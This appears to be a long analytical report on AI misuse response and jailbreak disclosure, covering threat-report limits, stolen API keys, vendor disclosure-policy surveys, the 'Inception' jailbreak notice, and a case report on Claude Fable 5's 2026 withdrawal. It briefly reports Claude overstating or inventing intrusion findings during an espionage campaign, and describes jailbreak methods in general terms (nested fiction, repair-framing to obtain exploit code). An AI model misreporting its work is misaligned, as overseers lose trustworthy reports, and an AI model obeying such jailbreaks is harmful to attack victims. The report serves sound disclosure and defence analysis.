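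The logs were not fully reliable evidence of harm, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Staff who investigate an AI agent's activity need to check its claims with the supposed victims, to avoid false alarms and to find out what the attacker obtained.

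*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) later compared the campaign with other cyber misuse of Claude. It covered 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The espionage group received the maximum risk score but used 30 known hacking techniques, fewer than several low-risk users did. The group was unusual because its software chained the techniques together with little human help. Counting suspicious techniques would therefore have been a poor way to find it.

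The same study found that the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for riskier work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the 832 aren't a random sample even of the accounts Anthropic banned.

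Threat reports generally cover a selected set of cases. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are its most notable ones, not typical misuse. A developer can't count misuse it never noticed, and it has some reason to publish the cases it handled well. If it reports twice as many cases next year, misuse may have doubled, or its detection may have improved. There is also no comparison group, such as a similar service that left the accounts open, to show how much harm the response prevented.

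### Stolen access, resale and what bans achieve

Attackers can use Claude through other companies' accounts by stealing the secret keys that identify those companies to the API. Criminals take these keys from apps, public code and hacked businesses. Anthropic points out that an attacker can resell a stolen key or use it at the owner's expense, and that the activity then looks like the owner's. Suspects linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month, switching between them to blend in with the owners' normal traffic.

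Suspending the whole account of an owner whose key was stolen would stop the misuse but could also shut down an innocent company's product. It is usually better to cancel the stolen key, tell the owner how the attacker may have obtained it, and issue a new one. Staff then need to check whether the same attacker is using other keys.

Stolen keys also supply resellers, who offer cheap access or get around country restrictions. One group of sellers advertised discounted Claude access, but secretly sent requests to a different model and stole customers' Anthropic login details. Jailbreaks can be part of the product too. In 2023, Shen and colleagues saw people on prompt-sharing websites starting to package jailbreaks with models as a ready-made service, so buyers didn't need to know how the jailbreaks worked.

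Bans often fail to keep determined users out. Anthropic banned the operator of the platform for life scientists, but the operator returned within days and was soon using accounts under new identities. Anthropic also banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it says Alibaba was using to collect Claude's answers as training data for its own models. Alibaba quickly moved the work to a second pool of accounts. These are Anthropic's accusations against a competitor, but they fit the general pattern that people with money and false identities can replace accounts quickly.

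A ban still interrupts an attacker's work, which matters most when the attacker is short of time or hasn't yet reached any victims. Anthropic stopped several influence operations before they found much of an audience. It now tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them so it can act against them all at once, and it asks some suspicious users to verify their identity. It doesn't publish the share of banned users who return, which would be hard to measure because those who successfully hide their identity look like new customers.

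Blocking can also push people toward other models. One researcher working on dangerous forms of bird flu used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because classifiers blocked such work on Anthropic's stronger models. Anthropic estimates these weaker models gave only limited help, so the safeguards did some good. Blocking helps less if the user finds an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic says employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu did this when they gave up on extracting Fable 5's hacking abilities and turned to Opus 4.6 and a rival American company's leading model. Warning other developers therefore helps make a ban work.

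### What a delay costs: a hypothetical calculation

Since developers rarely publish the times and numbers involved, the cost of a delay has to be estimated. If the rate of attempts stays constant,

successful uses = attempts per hour × success rate × hours until the fix works

Suppose people make 200 attempts an hour with a new jailbreak, 80% succeed, and a filter starts working after 24 hours. The jailbreak succeeds 200 × 0.8 × 24 = 3,840 times. If staff detect it five hours sooner and take just as long to build the filter, they prevent 200 × 0.8 × 5 = 800 of those successes.

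The table adds two invented variations. In one, after six hours, staff apply a rough containment measure that cuts the success rate to 20%. In the other, the jailbreak spreads and attempts double every six hours, from 200 to 1,600 an hour by the end of the day.

| Scenario | Successful uses before the filter works |
|---|---|
| Steady attempts, filter after 24 hours | 3,840 |
| Steady attempts, detection five hours sooner | 3,040 |
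| Steady attempts, containment after six hours | 1,680 |
| Doubling attempts, filter after 24 hours | 14,400 |
| Doubling attempts, detection five hours sooner | 8,000 |

In this example, imperfect containment after six hours prevents more misuse than detecting the jailbreak five hours sooner. Early detection becomes much more valuable if the jailbreak is spreading, because the five hours it saves are the ones with the most attempts. Staff should check whether attempts are rising before they decide how long to wait for a better fix.

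One serious use of an exploit can matter more than thousands of trivial ones, so the number of successful uses doesn't measure harm. Harm also depends on how fast the attacker works. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a developer that patches jailbreaks every 24 hours, and suggests that an attacker might get only a few answers before the patch because the rest of the harmful project takes place away from the model. That is plausible for laboratory work, but the espionage group's software sent Claude several requests a second at its peak. A daily patch comes too late against such an attacker unless the developer also limits how fast accounts can send requests or suspends them within minutes.

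## Surveys of disclosure policies, and the dispute over what to publish

Developers can't fix a jailbreak or warn others about it until they know it exists, and the person who finds it often works elsewhere. A disclosure policy states where outsiders can report flaws, which kinds of flaws the company accepts reports about, and what they may publish afterwards. Many AI companies have no such policy. Few of the existing policies mention jailbreaks, and most of those that do exclude them.

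### What AI companies accept

The largest survey is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper by Piao, Li and Woods. Their preprint, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, describes the method in detail.

Many firms that advertise AI hardly use it, so the researchers started from product lists in nine AI categories kept by Gartner, a market research firm. Merging duplicates left 264 companies. The researchers looked for reporting channels on bug bounty platforms, in the standard files where websites list security contacts, and on the companies' own sites. They found that 40% of the companies ran a paid bug bounty, 16% ran a programme without rewards, and 8% gave only an email address or similar contact. The other 36% had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw.

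The 36% figure is a poor guide to the makers of well-known chatbots, because a small seller of data tools counts as much as OpenAI. Only 8% of companies that provide models had no channel, compared with 68% of those that sell platforms for data science and machine learning.

Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by subject. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (this measure corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). One researcher then labelled the rest. The table shows how often policies accepted or excluded some of the flaws they named.

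| Flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks represents three of eleven policies, so one company could move it by nine points by changing its policy. The overall pattern is more reliable. Companies accept flaws that resemble ordinary security failures or threaten their own property, and are much less willing to accept reports about what a model writes. The labels also overlap because a successful jailbreak produces harmful output, so the same finding might qualify at one company and not at another, depending on what the reporter calls it.

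Companies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be impossible. Meta objected that some flaws can't be reproduced consistently, and GitHub accepted a low risk in exchange for usability. Google's first argument holds when a user gets the model to insult them, but not when a jailbreak helps someone attack a hospital, because the victims are outside the session. The lack of a complete fix isn't a good reason to refuse reports either, since a developer can still suspend accounts or search its logs.

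A reporter also needs to know whether the company might sue. A safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. Overall, roughly one in five of the 264 companies offered one. About two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI committed to a response time, compared with 31% of the rest.

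Piao and colleagues sort the companies into 46 that clarify how to report AI flaws, 115 that are silent about them and 103 that are "restrictive". By the study's figures, 96 of the 103 appear to be the companies with no reporting channel at all. Some of these may never have thought about AI flaw reports, although the label "restrictive" suggests deliberate refusal.

Policies have changed quickly. The earliest AI-related change in the study dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded an AI product from its bug bounty. Seven companies made such changes in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024. To see whether policies had kept up, the researchers compared them with 320 reported AI incidents and 260 academic papers. The preprint concluded that policies had lagged behind both, while the final abstract says only that vendors "may" act later. The caution is reasonable because the incident database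 includes harms, such as discrimination, that may not suit a bug bounty. More usefully, the study found that most of the incidents concerned unsafe content, while companies and researchers concentrated on technical attacks.

### What happens after someone sends a report

A survey of policies can't show whether anyone reads the reports, how long repairs take or whether they work. Ten of the companies also ran private programmes whose scope outsiders couldn't see. The policy history ends in August 2025, before Anthropic opened its programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5.

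A survey that covers only written policies can count a reporting channel as working when it fails in practice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave encountered one such case. The bounty rules of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, direct reports about its models to a safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

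Google prefers to receive reports through its products, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried that as well. They could mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form about unlawful content, but neither option let them describe the technique that produced the answer. Staff who received such a report would have had to work out the jailbreak themselves. Google says that fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The Rapid Response experiment supports their claim for quick classifier updates, but Google may still be right about the underlying model.

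Personal contacts with developers help, but not always enough. Gleave reports that the developers FAR.AI works with listen to its findings but dispute their severity and set their own timetables for fixes.

The authors suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from replying to jailbreak reports, because a record that they knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. They cite legal scholars who made this argument in 2024, but no case in which a company ignored a report for this reason. An unanswered email is also such a record, and would probably look worse in court than a reply.

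All of this evidence comes from two people who want to change the system. A better test would be to send comparable reports to many companies and record how long each took to reply, reproduce the jailbreak and fix it. Software researchers can work from public advisories and version histories, but a developer can change a hosted model without announcing it.

### The "Inception" notice

One jailbreak report went through a coordinator, the CERT Coordination Center, which is part of Carnegie Mellon University and has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988. Part of the report's history is public. The center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked on many companies' chatbots with almost the same wording.

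David Kuszmar reported the first technique and named it "Inception". It sets one fictional scenario inside another until the model behaves as though its rules no longer apply, and it affected products from eight companies. Jacob Liddle reported the other, which begins by asking the model how it should not reply and affected products from seven of the eight companies. The Center published both on 25 April 2025, describing the general idea without printing any prompts.

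| Company | Date notified | Days before publication | Statement in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

Microsoft is missing from this list of contacts, although the notice names its Copilot among the affected products.

The notice also doesn't identify which vendors changed their services or how. According to the notice, various affected vendors had provided statements and "altered services to prevent the jailbreak", but it includes only DeepSeek's statement. A business that used one of the other chatbots couldn't tell from the notice whether its supplier had done anything. A company may have fixed its service without sending a statement, so the lack of one doesn't show that it ignored the report.

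DeepSeek replied that Inception was a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protection. The notice gives DeepSeek's status for Inception as "Not Affected", even though its main text lists DeepSeek as affected. A reader who saw only the status would think the jailbreak had failed on DeepSeek, when the company's objection was to how the problem was classified.

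The Center rated each jailbreak as low severity on its own. It was more concerned that nearly identical wording worked on so many systems, which suggested that the companies' safeguards shared a weakness.

In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in July 2026, Kuszmar (2026) reported several exploits that worked on nearly all major language models and called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report that links to IEEE Spectrum, there were seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

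A few days before Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026, he tried Inception on Claude again, and the same prompts still worked. He says Anthropic didn't answer his reports. If his account is right, "resolved" was the wrong status by then. Anthropic had had the original prompts for more than a year, and rerunning them as a regression test would have taken little effort.

At least two explanations are possible: the original fix failed from the start, or it worked until Anthropic replaced the model with a newer one. iGuRu.gr doesn't identify the Claude model or give the number of attempts, so we can't tell from its report which happened. It lists examples ranging from petrol bombs to uranium enrichment, but doesn't make clear which of these Claude produced in the retest. If Inception now unlocks only widely available information, Anthropic could reasonably decide that blocking it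 would cause too many false positives. But then it should have told the researcher that it had accepted the risk rather than resolved it.

Old jailbreaks have also kept working on other companies' models. Futurism reported that researchers at Ben-Gurion University found many leading models still vulnerable to a technique that had been known for more than seven months.

### What to publish, and when

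There are good arguments for each of four ways to handle a working jailbreak: publish it immediately, publish it after a fixed period, tell only developers and governments, or announce the finding but keep the method private.

Immediate publication gives everyone the same information at the same time. Companies that build on the model can switch off a risky feature, and developers that nobody thought to notify can start on a fix, sometimes from a single example. It also puts pressure on a company that has ignored private reports. And secrecy may gain less time than people expect, because others may find the same technique. If independent discoveries happen at random, on average once every 30 days, the chance that at least one other person has found it after t days is

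1 − e^(−t/30)

This is about 21% after a week and 95% after 90 days. The true rate is unknown and surely differs between jailbreaks, but a simple technique probably won't stay secret for long.

But publication also gives a working prompt to people who could never have found one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help design explosives and plan attacks. Others may sell what they find. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking actor called Trim who built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. This shows there is a market for packaged jailbreaks, but not that Trim got the technique from a publication.

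A fixed period between report and publication gives developers time to fix a flaw. Because everyone knows the date in advance, a company can't keep asking for another month, and the researcher can eventually take credit. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes software flaws 45 days after the first report, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally allows 90 days. The period could often be shorter for hosted models, since many classifier updates take only days and customers have nothing to install.

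The argument for telling only developers and governments is strongest for biological and chemical weapons, where one successful attack could do more harm than years of public discussion could prevent. Most users can't act on a warning about a hosted model, whereas a government can test other companies' models and help protect likely targets. But a company with no publication deadline can delay the fix without anyone noticing. Strict secrecy can also drive researchers away from official channels. Anthropic has warned that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid channel might sell jailbreaks on the black market, and many jailbreakers already post their findings on X instead of signing the confidentiality agreements that bounties require.

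A researcher can publish a finding without the method, stating the model, the kind of harm, the date of the report and whether the developer has fixed the problem. This lets the public hold the company to account without giving attackers instructions. Project Zero began doing something similar for software in 2025, naming the affected product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw. But an experienced attacker could probably reconstruct a simple role-play jailbreak from one sentence about how it works, so the researcher has to decide how much of the idea to reveal as well as whether to publish the prompts.

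Outsiders also can't check a method they haven't seen. In July 2026, the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny, who is known for posting jailbreaks of new models soon after release, withheld one that Pliny claimed was universal. This prevented others from copying it, but the public had to take the claim on trust. When a jailbreak is withheld, the developer can't start on a fix unless it gets the prompts privately, and it has an interest in playing down the claim. An independent tester could check the claim by trying the jailbreak on a range of blocked requests and publishing only the results.

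Jailbreaks put all four approaches under strain, since a complete fix may never exist and the same technique may work on many companies' models.

| Approach | If there is no complete fix | If many companies are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Attackers can keep adapting a public prompt | All developers can start immediately, but users of the slowest are exposed longest |
| Publish after a fixed period | The date arrives whether or not the model is safe | One deadline has to suit fast and slow companies |
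| Tell developers and governments only | The secret may have to last for years | Anyone missing from the contact list stays vulnerable |
| Publish the finding only | The method can stay private for as long as it is dangerous | Each company still needs the method through a private channel |

Waiting for every company to block a jailbreak before publishing it is rarely realistic. If eight companies each independently have an 80% chance of blocking it by the deadline, the probability that all eight succeed is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Publishing everything on the deadline would then usually expose the users of at least one company, while waiting for all eight would let the slowest company block publication.

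When a jailbreak gives serious help with a dangerous task, it is probably best to disclose it in stages. The researcher would immediately send the full method to every affected developer and to a government testing body. On a fixed date, a coordinator would publish the finding and each company's response, but would withhold the prompts while they still worked on a widely used hosted model. Companies would still be under pressure from a deadline. Researchers can usually publish minor jailbreaks in full after a few weeks, which gives others material for testing defences. There is little reason to hide the exact prompts from defenders if attackers are already sharing them.

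Open-weight models need a different rule, because old copies will stay vulnerable indefinitely. People who have the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so a published jailbreak often gives them little new ability. The exception is a jailbreak that also works on better-protected hosted models, and the researcher should test for that before publishing.

### Standard reports and legal protection

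Inception had a coordinator but no agreed test of whether the companies had a flaw to fix. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose one in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, which also proposed the statistical threshold for reports. Developers would publish an extended model card, a document that states what the model is for and how it should behave. An outsider could then report any departure from the card as a flaw, whether or not it involved a security failure. The scope could grow as people found new uses for the model. Automated checks would help verify reports, and an independent panel would settle disputes. Under this system, DeepSeek's distinction between a jailbreak and an architectural flaw would have mattered much less, because the panel would have asked whether the chatbot wrote something that its card ruled out.

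How well this worked would depend on the quality of the cards. A company could protect itself by promising very little in its card, while a card that ruled out every harmful answer would make almost any successful prompt a valid report.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with broad scope and legal protection, and a shared centre that passes reports to everyone affected. A standard report would identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw and state which policy it violates. For a jailbreak, it should also give the number of attempts. "It worked on Claude" is hard to act on. A report that a technique succeeded in 14 of 50 attempts on a named version, with the default system prompt, helps staff plan how many attempts they need to reproduce it and gives them a baseline for testing the fix.

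Researchers need legal protection because testing for harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use. The developer could sue them, but more often it closes their accounts. An automated system that suspends accounts can't easily distinguish a tester from an attacker. Registering testers in advance would help them but not people who discover a jailbreak by accident, who need a way to appeal and recover their accounts.

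A safe harbour can't cover everyone who claims to be doing research. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that it was testing defences for security firms. A sensible policy would therefore protect people only if they report promptly, test no more than necessary and don't use or spread the dangerous output. Even a generous promise from one company wouldn't bind prosecutors or other developers whose models the researcher also tested.

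Barton-Cooper and Gleave focus on the period between the report and publication. They accept that confidentiality agreements should cover full prompts and harmful answers, but want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and to tell governments and other affected developers before then. They also want companies to publish their criteria for severity, let reporters appeal to an independent expert and accept reports throughout the year. Anthropic's Fable 5 programme already lets researchers publish at a time coordinated with the company, and report to other vendors, without a confidentiality agreement. Other developers could presumably offer the same terms, at least for hacking.

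The longer-term proposal is for an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade reports. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Participating companies would fund the rewards, and the clearinghouse would publish statistics on the number of jailbreaks, their severity and how long each developer took to fix them.

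Part of the infrastructure for a clearinghouse already exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports into the CERT Coordination Center's process. However, the Inception notice shows how little a coordinator can do when a company doesn't answer. A clearinghouse would need contracts or a law requiring developers to reply and give it access for retesting.

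It would also hold an unusually dangerous collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need strong security. Funding it is also awkward, because if a few large developers supply most of the money, they could threaten to withdraw it after an unfavourable severity rating. Fixed contributions agreed several years ahead would reduce this risk, as would some government funding.

### Sharing between developers

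Developers can also exchange information directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced models. A member that confirms a universal jailbreak could send the prompts and its generated variants to the others, which could test their own models the same day and add the variants to their classifiers' training data. A public notice would take weeks and would have to leave out the most useful details.

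Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use this channel heavily, but also ask for public information on how much they use it. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether companies exchange jailbreaks every week or only sign agreements to do so. Members have some reason to hold back, because a warning reveals a weakness in their own model to a competitor, but they also benefit from sharing if the competitor may warn them next time.

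The Inception jailbreak worked on products from DeepSeek and Mistral, neither of which belonged to the Forum in 2025. A warning sent only to members would not have reached either company or the smaller companies that host open-weight models. A member that finds a jailbreak affecting outsiders therefore needs another way to warn them, perhaps through a government body or the CERT Coordination Center.

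The Forum could answer the question about use without revealing any jailbreaks. It could publish how many its members shared each quarter, how many companies tested them, and the median time from a warning to a tested fix.

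## Case report: the withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

In June 2026, a single jailbreak report led to the worldwide withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, three days after its release. The model stayed offline for about two and a half weeks while Anthropic built a new classifier and negotiated with the US government. Accounts from Anthropic, US officials and an outside expert who read the report differ on how dangerous the jailbreak was and whether Anthropic refused to act.

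| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 9–11 June | A well-known jailbreaker claims to have broken Fable 5, and Amazon researchers report a different technique to Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells US officials about the technique |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic shuts down both models |
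| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |
| 7 August | Anthropic narrows the biology safeguards |
| September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1, with fewer false positives in cybersecurity |

### The release

Anthropic had kept its Mythos models from the general public since April because of their hacking ability. With Fable 5, it released the same model to the public but used classifiers to send requests about cybersecurity and most of biology to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In an internal test, an automated attacker completed 5% of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, according to Anthropic, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only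 after 27 turns on average, so the model could do some of the work before being blocked. Anthropic also began storing all traffic on these models for 30 days so that staff could investigate new jailbreaks.

US officials knew the release was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government several times and nobody objected. An executive order of 2 June had just asked agencies to set up a voluntary system for sharing new models with the government before release. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test.

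Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. The company was fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a few weeks before the release, officials had also threatened export controls because a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had revoked the access without any such threat. The Amazon report therefore reached officials who already doubted Anthropic's judgement.

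### From a report to a shutdown

Pliny made the first public jailbreak claim, posting screenshots of Fable 5 answering questions on subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a weakness of nearly all language models. The company said this did not disable the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. Staff also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content.

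The Amazon researchers reported their jailbreak privately. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, say Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

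The accounts of 12 June differ. An official said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was fairly simple and that other models could do the same things. The export control order arrived at 5.21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

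The order required a licence before foreign nationals in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, although the order didn't explicitly require a complete shutdown. A company that had already verified its customers might have kept part of the service running. The order may also have slowed the repair, because without a licence Anthropic's foreign employees couldn't use the model whose safeguards needed work.

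### What the Amazon researchers showed

Before the order arrived, Anthropic had shared the researchers' paper with Katie Moussouris to get an outside opinion. Moussouris helped write both ISO/IEC standards on vulnerability disclosure and handling, and she sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, because software maintainers need to find flaws, fix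 them and confirm that the fixes work.

This work is hard to classify because a test script may have to attempt an attack to check that a repair stops it. The same script can then demonstrate the attack on an unrepaired copy of the software. On 12 June, Anthropic described the technique only as a way of identifying a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. That detail makes the government's concern easier to understand, because Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block the automatic generation of exploits.

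Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same work. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it listed, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. On this evidence, the outputs in the report added almost nothing to what attackers could already do.

The comparison is less informative about the technique itself. The researchers had tested it on vulnerabilities that weaker models could also find, so matching results from those models were unsurprising. A better test would use the same technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the only tests it describes are on the vulnerabilities in the report. If the technique also worked on harder flaws, it would be much more serious than the first examples suggested.

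Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, and Moussouris's description of the paper doesn't support Fox Business's stronger claim. Separate evidence from the other five companies could change this assessment, but no public account describes any.

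### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's version the day after the shutdown. According to Tom's Hardware, he said a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government had imposed the controls reluctantly and wanted to lift them once Anthropic patched the jailbreak.

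Sources close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. They said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that the first call included no details, only a demand to take the model down. One official claimed to have heard that Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat, which a source close to the company also denied.

Both sides may have described the same conversations honestly. When an engineer doing triage explains that a jailbreak is harmless, an official who has asked for a fix may hear a refusal. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives some support to the officials' view. It called the order a misunderstanding and disputed the danger, but announced no new safeguard or temporary measure against the technique.

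Anthropic had at most three days to respond to Amazon's report, and no developer could properly retrain, test and release a classifier in 90 minutes. Anthropic might have been able to lower a threshold or send more security-related coding requests to Opus 4.8 for a few days. This would have blocked a lot of harmless work, but far less than the shutdown did. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The source had an interest in blaming Anthropic, so this claim is weak evidence that a partial measure would have satisfied officials.

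Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. AISI has broken every model it has tested, which supports this argument. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer can currently provide. In the eventual settlement, Anthropic agreed to less, blocking one technique and promising closer cooperation.

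In July, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, told Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the model's risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, as the body that assesses models. Yet Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". That is Anthropic's paraphrase, and the company doesn't say when the tests took place. The government has not published any evidence it may have had on 12 June that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos-level hacking.

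### Whether anyone had found a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's defence depended partly on its statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but its own system card reported an AISI result that seems to be evidence against that statement.

| Date | Anthropic's document | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | System card | A universal jailbreak unblocks most or all hacking tasks at once. AISI needed a few hours to make a jailbreak for single exchanges, and about two more days to make it sometimes work for several steps of an agentic task. |
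| 9 June | Launch post | Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak for long agentic tasks, but AISI had made progress towards one. |
| 12 June | Statement on the order | No tester had found a universal jailbreak. |
| 30 June | Redeployment post | Nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak, and the jailbreaks reported so far were minor. |

If a universal jailbreak must let the model complete long hacking tasks reliably, there is no direct contradiction, because AISI had not achieved that by 9 June. If it only has to get the model to answer a wide range of questions in single exchanges, AISI's technique may well have qualified. The technique worked in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, though AISI didn't report what share of questions it unlocked.

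The launch post specified long agentic tasks. In a statement three days later, Anthropic dropped that qualification and mentioned AISI only as one of the organisations that had tested the safeguards. Someone who read only that statement would have thought the testers had made much less progress than they had. The claim was defensible, but Anthropic left out the most relevant evidence against it.

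Anthropic's description of the reported jailbreaks as minor is harder to reconcile with the system card. Anthropic defines a minor jailbreak as one that reaches requests in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, but not the core harmful behaviour. But AISI reported several steps of malicious tool use. Anthropic may have meant only jailbreaks reported after the release, or it may have judged that AISI's outputs gave little real help, but it didn't explain.

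AISI called its results interim and warned against judging the safeguards' strength by the time it took. It was still working on longer tasks when Fable 5 came out, so the system card doesn't show whether Anthropic's statement was still true on 30 June. AISI's result had been public since the first day, and it was a better reason than the Amazon paper for a government to worry about access to Mythos's abilities.

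### The legal dispute

US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a hosted model counts as such a release, because users receive answers but not the weights or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

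Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS had concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The Commerce Department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Mayer Brown also accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence services, but the order covered every foreign national, regardless of country or purpose.

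A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter in which House members questioned this new use of export controls. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. BIS told Congress that it had not done an interagency review and that this kind of order didn't require one. The agency's head also said companies now knew it had tools to limit the spread of their models. Developers should therefore prepare for another order at short notice, even if a court might later reject it.

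### The new classifier

The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June, it allowed certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had cited significant progress in addressing the risks. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because its users were a small, approved group. Fable 5 could not return until there was a measure that would work for the general public.

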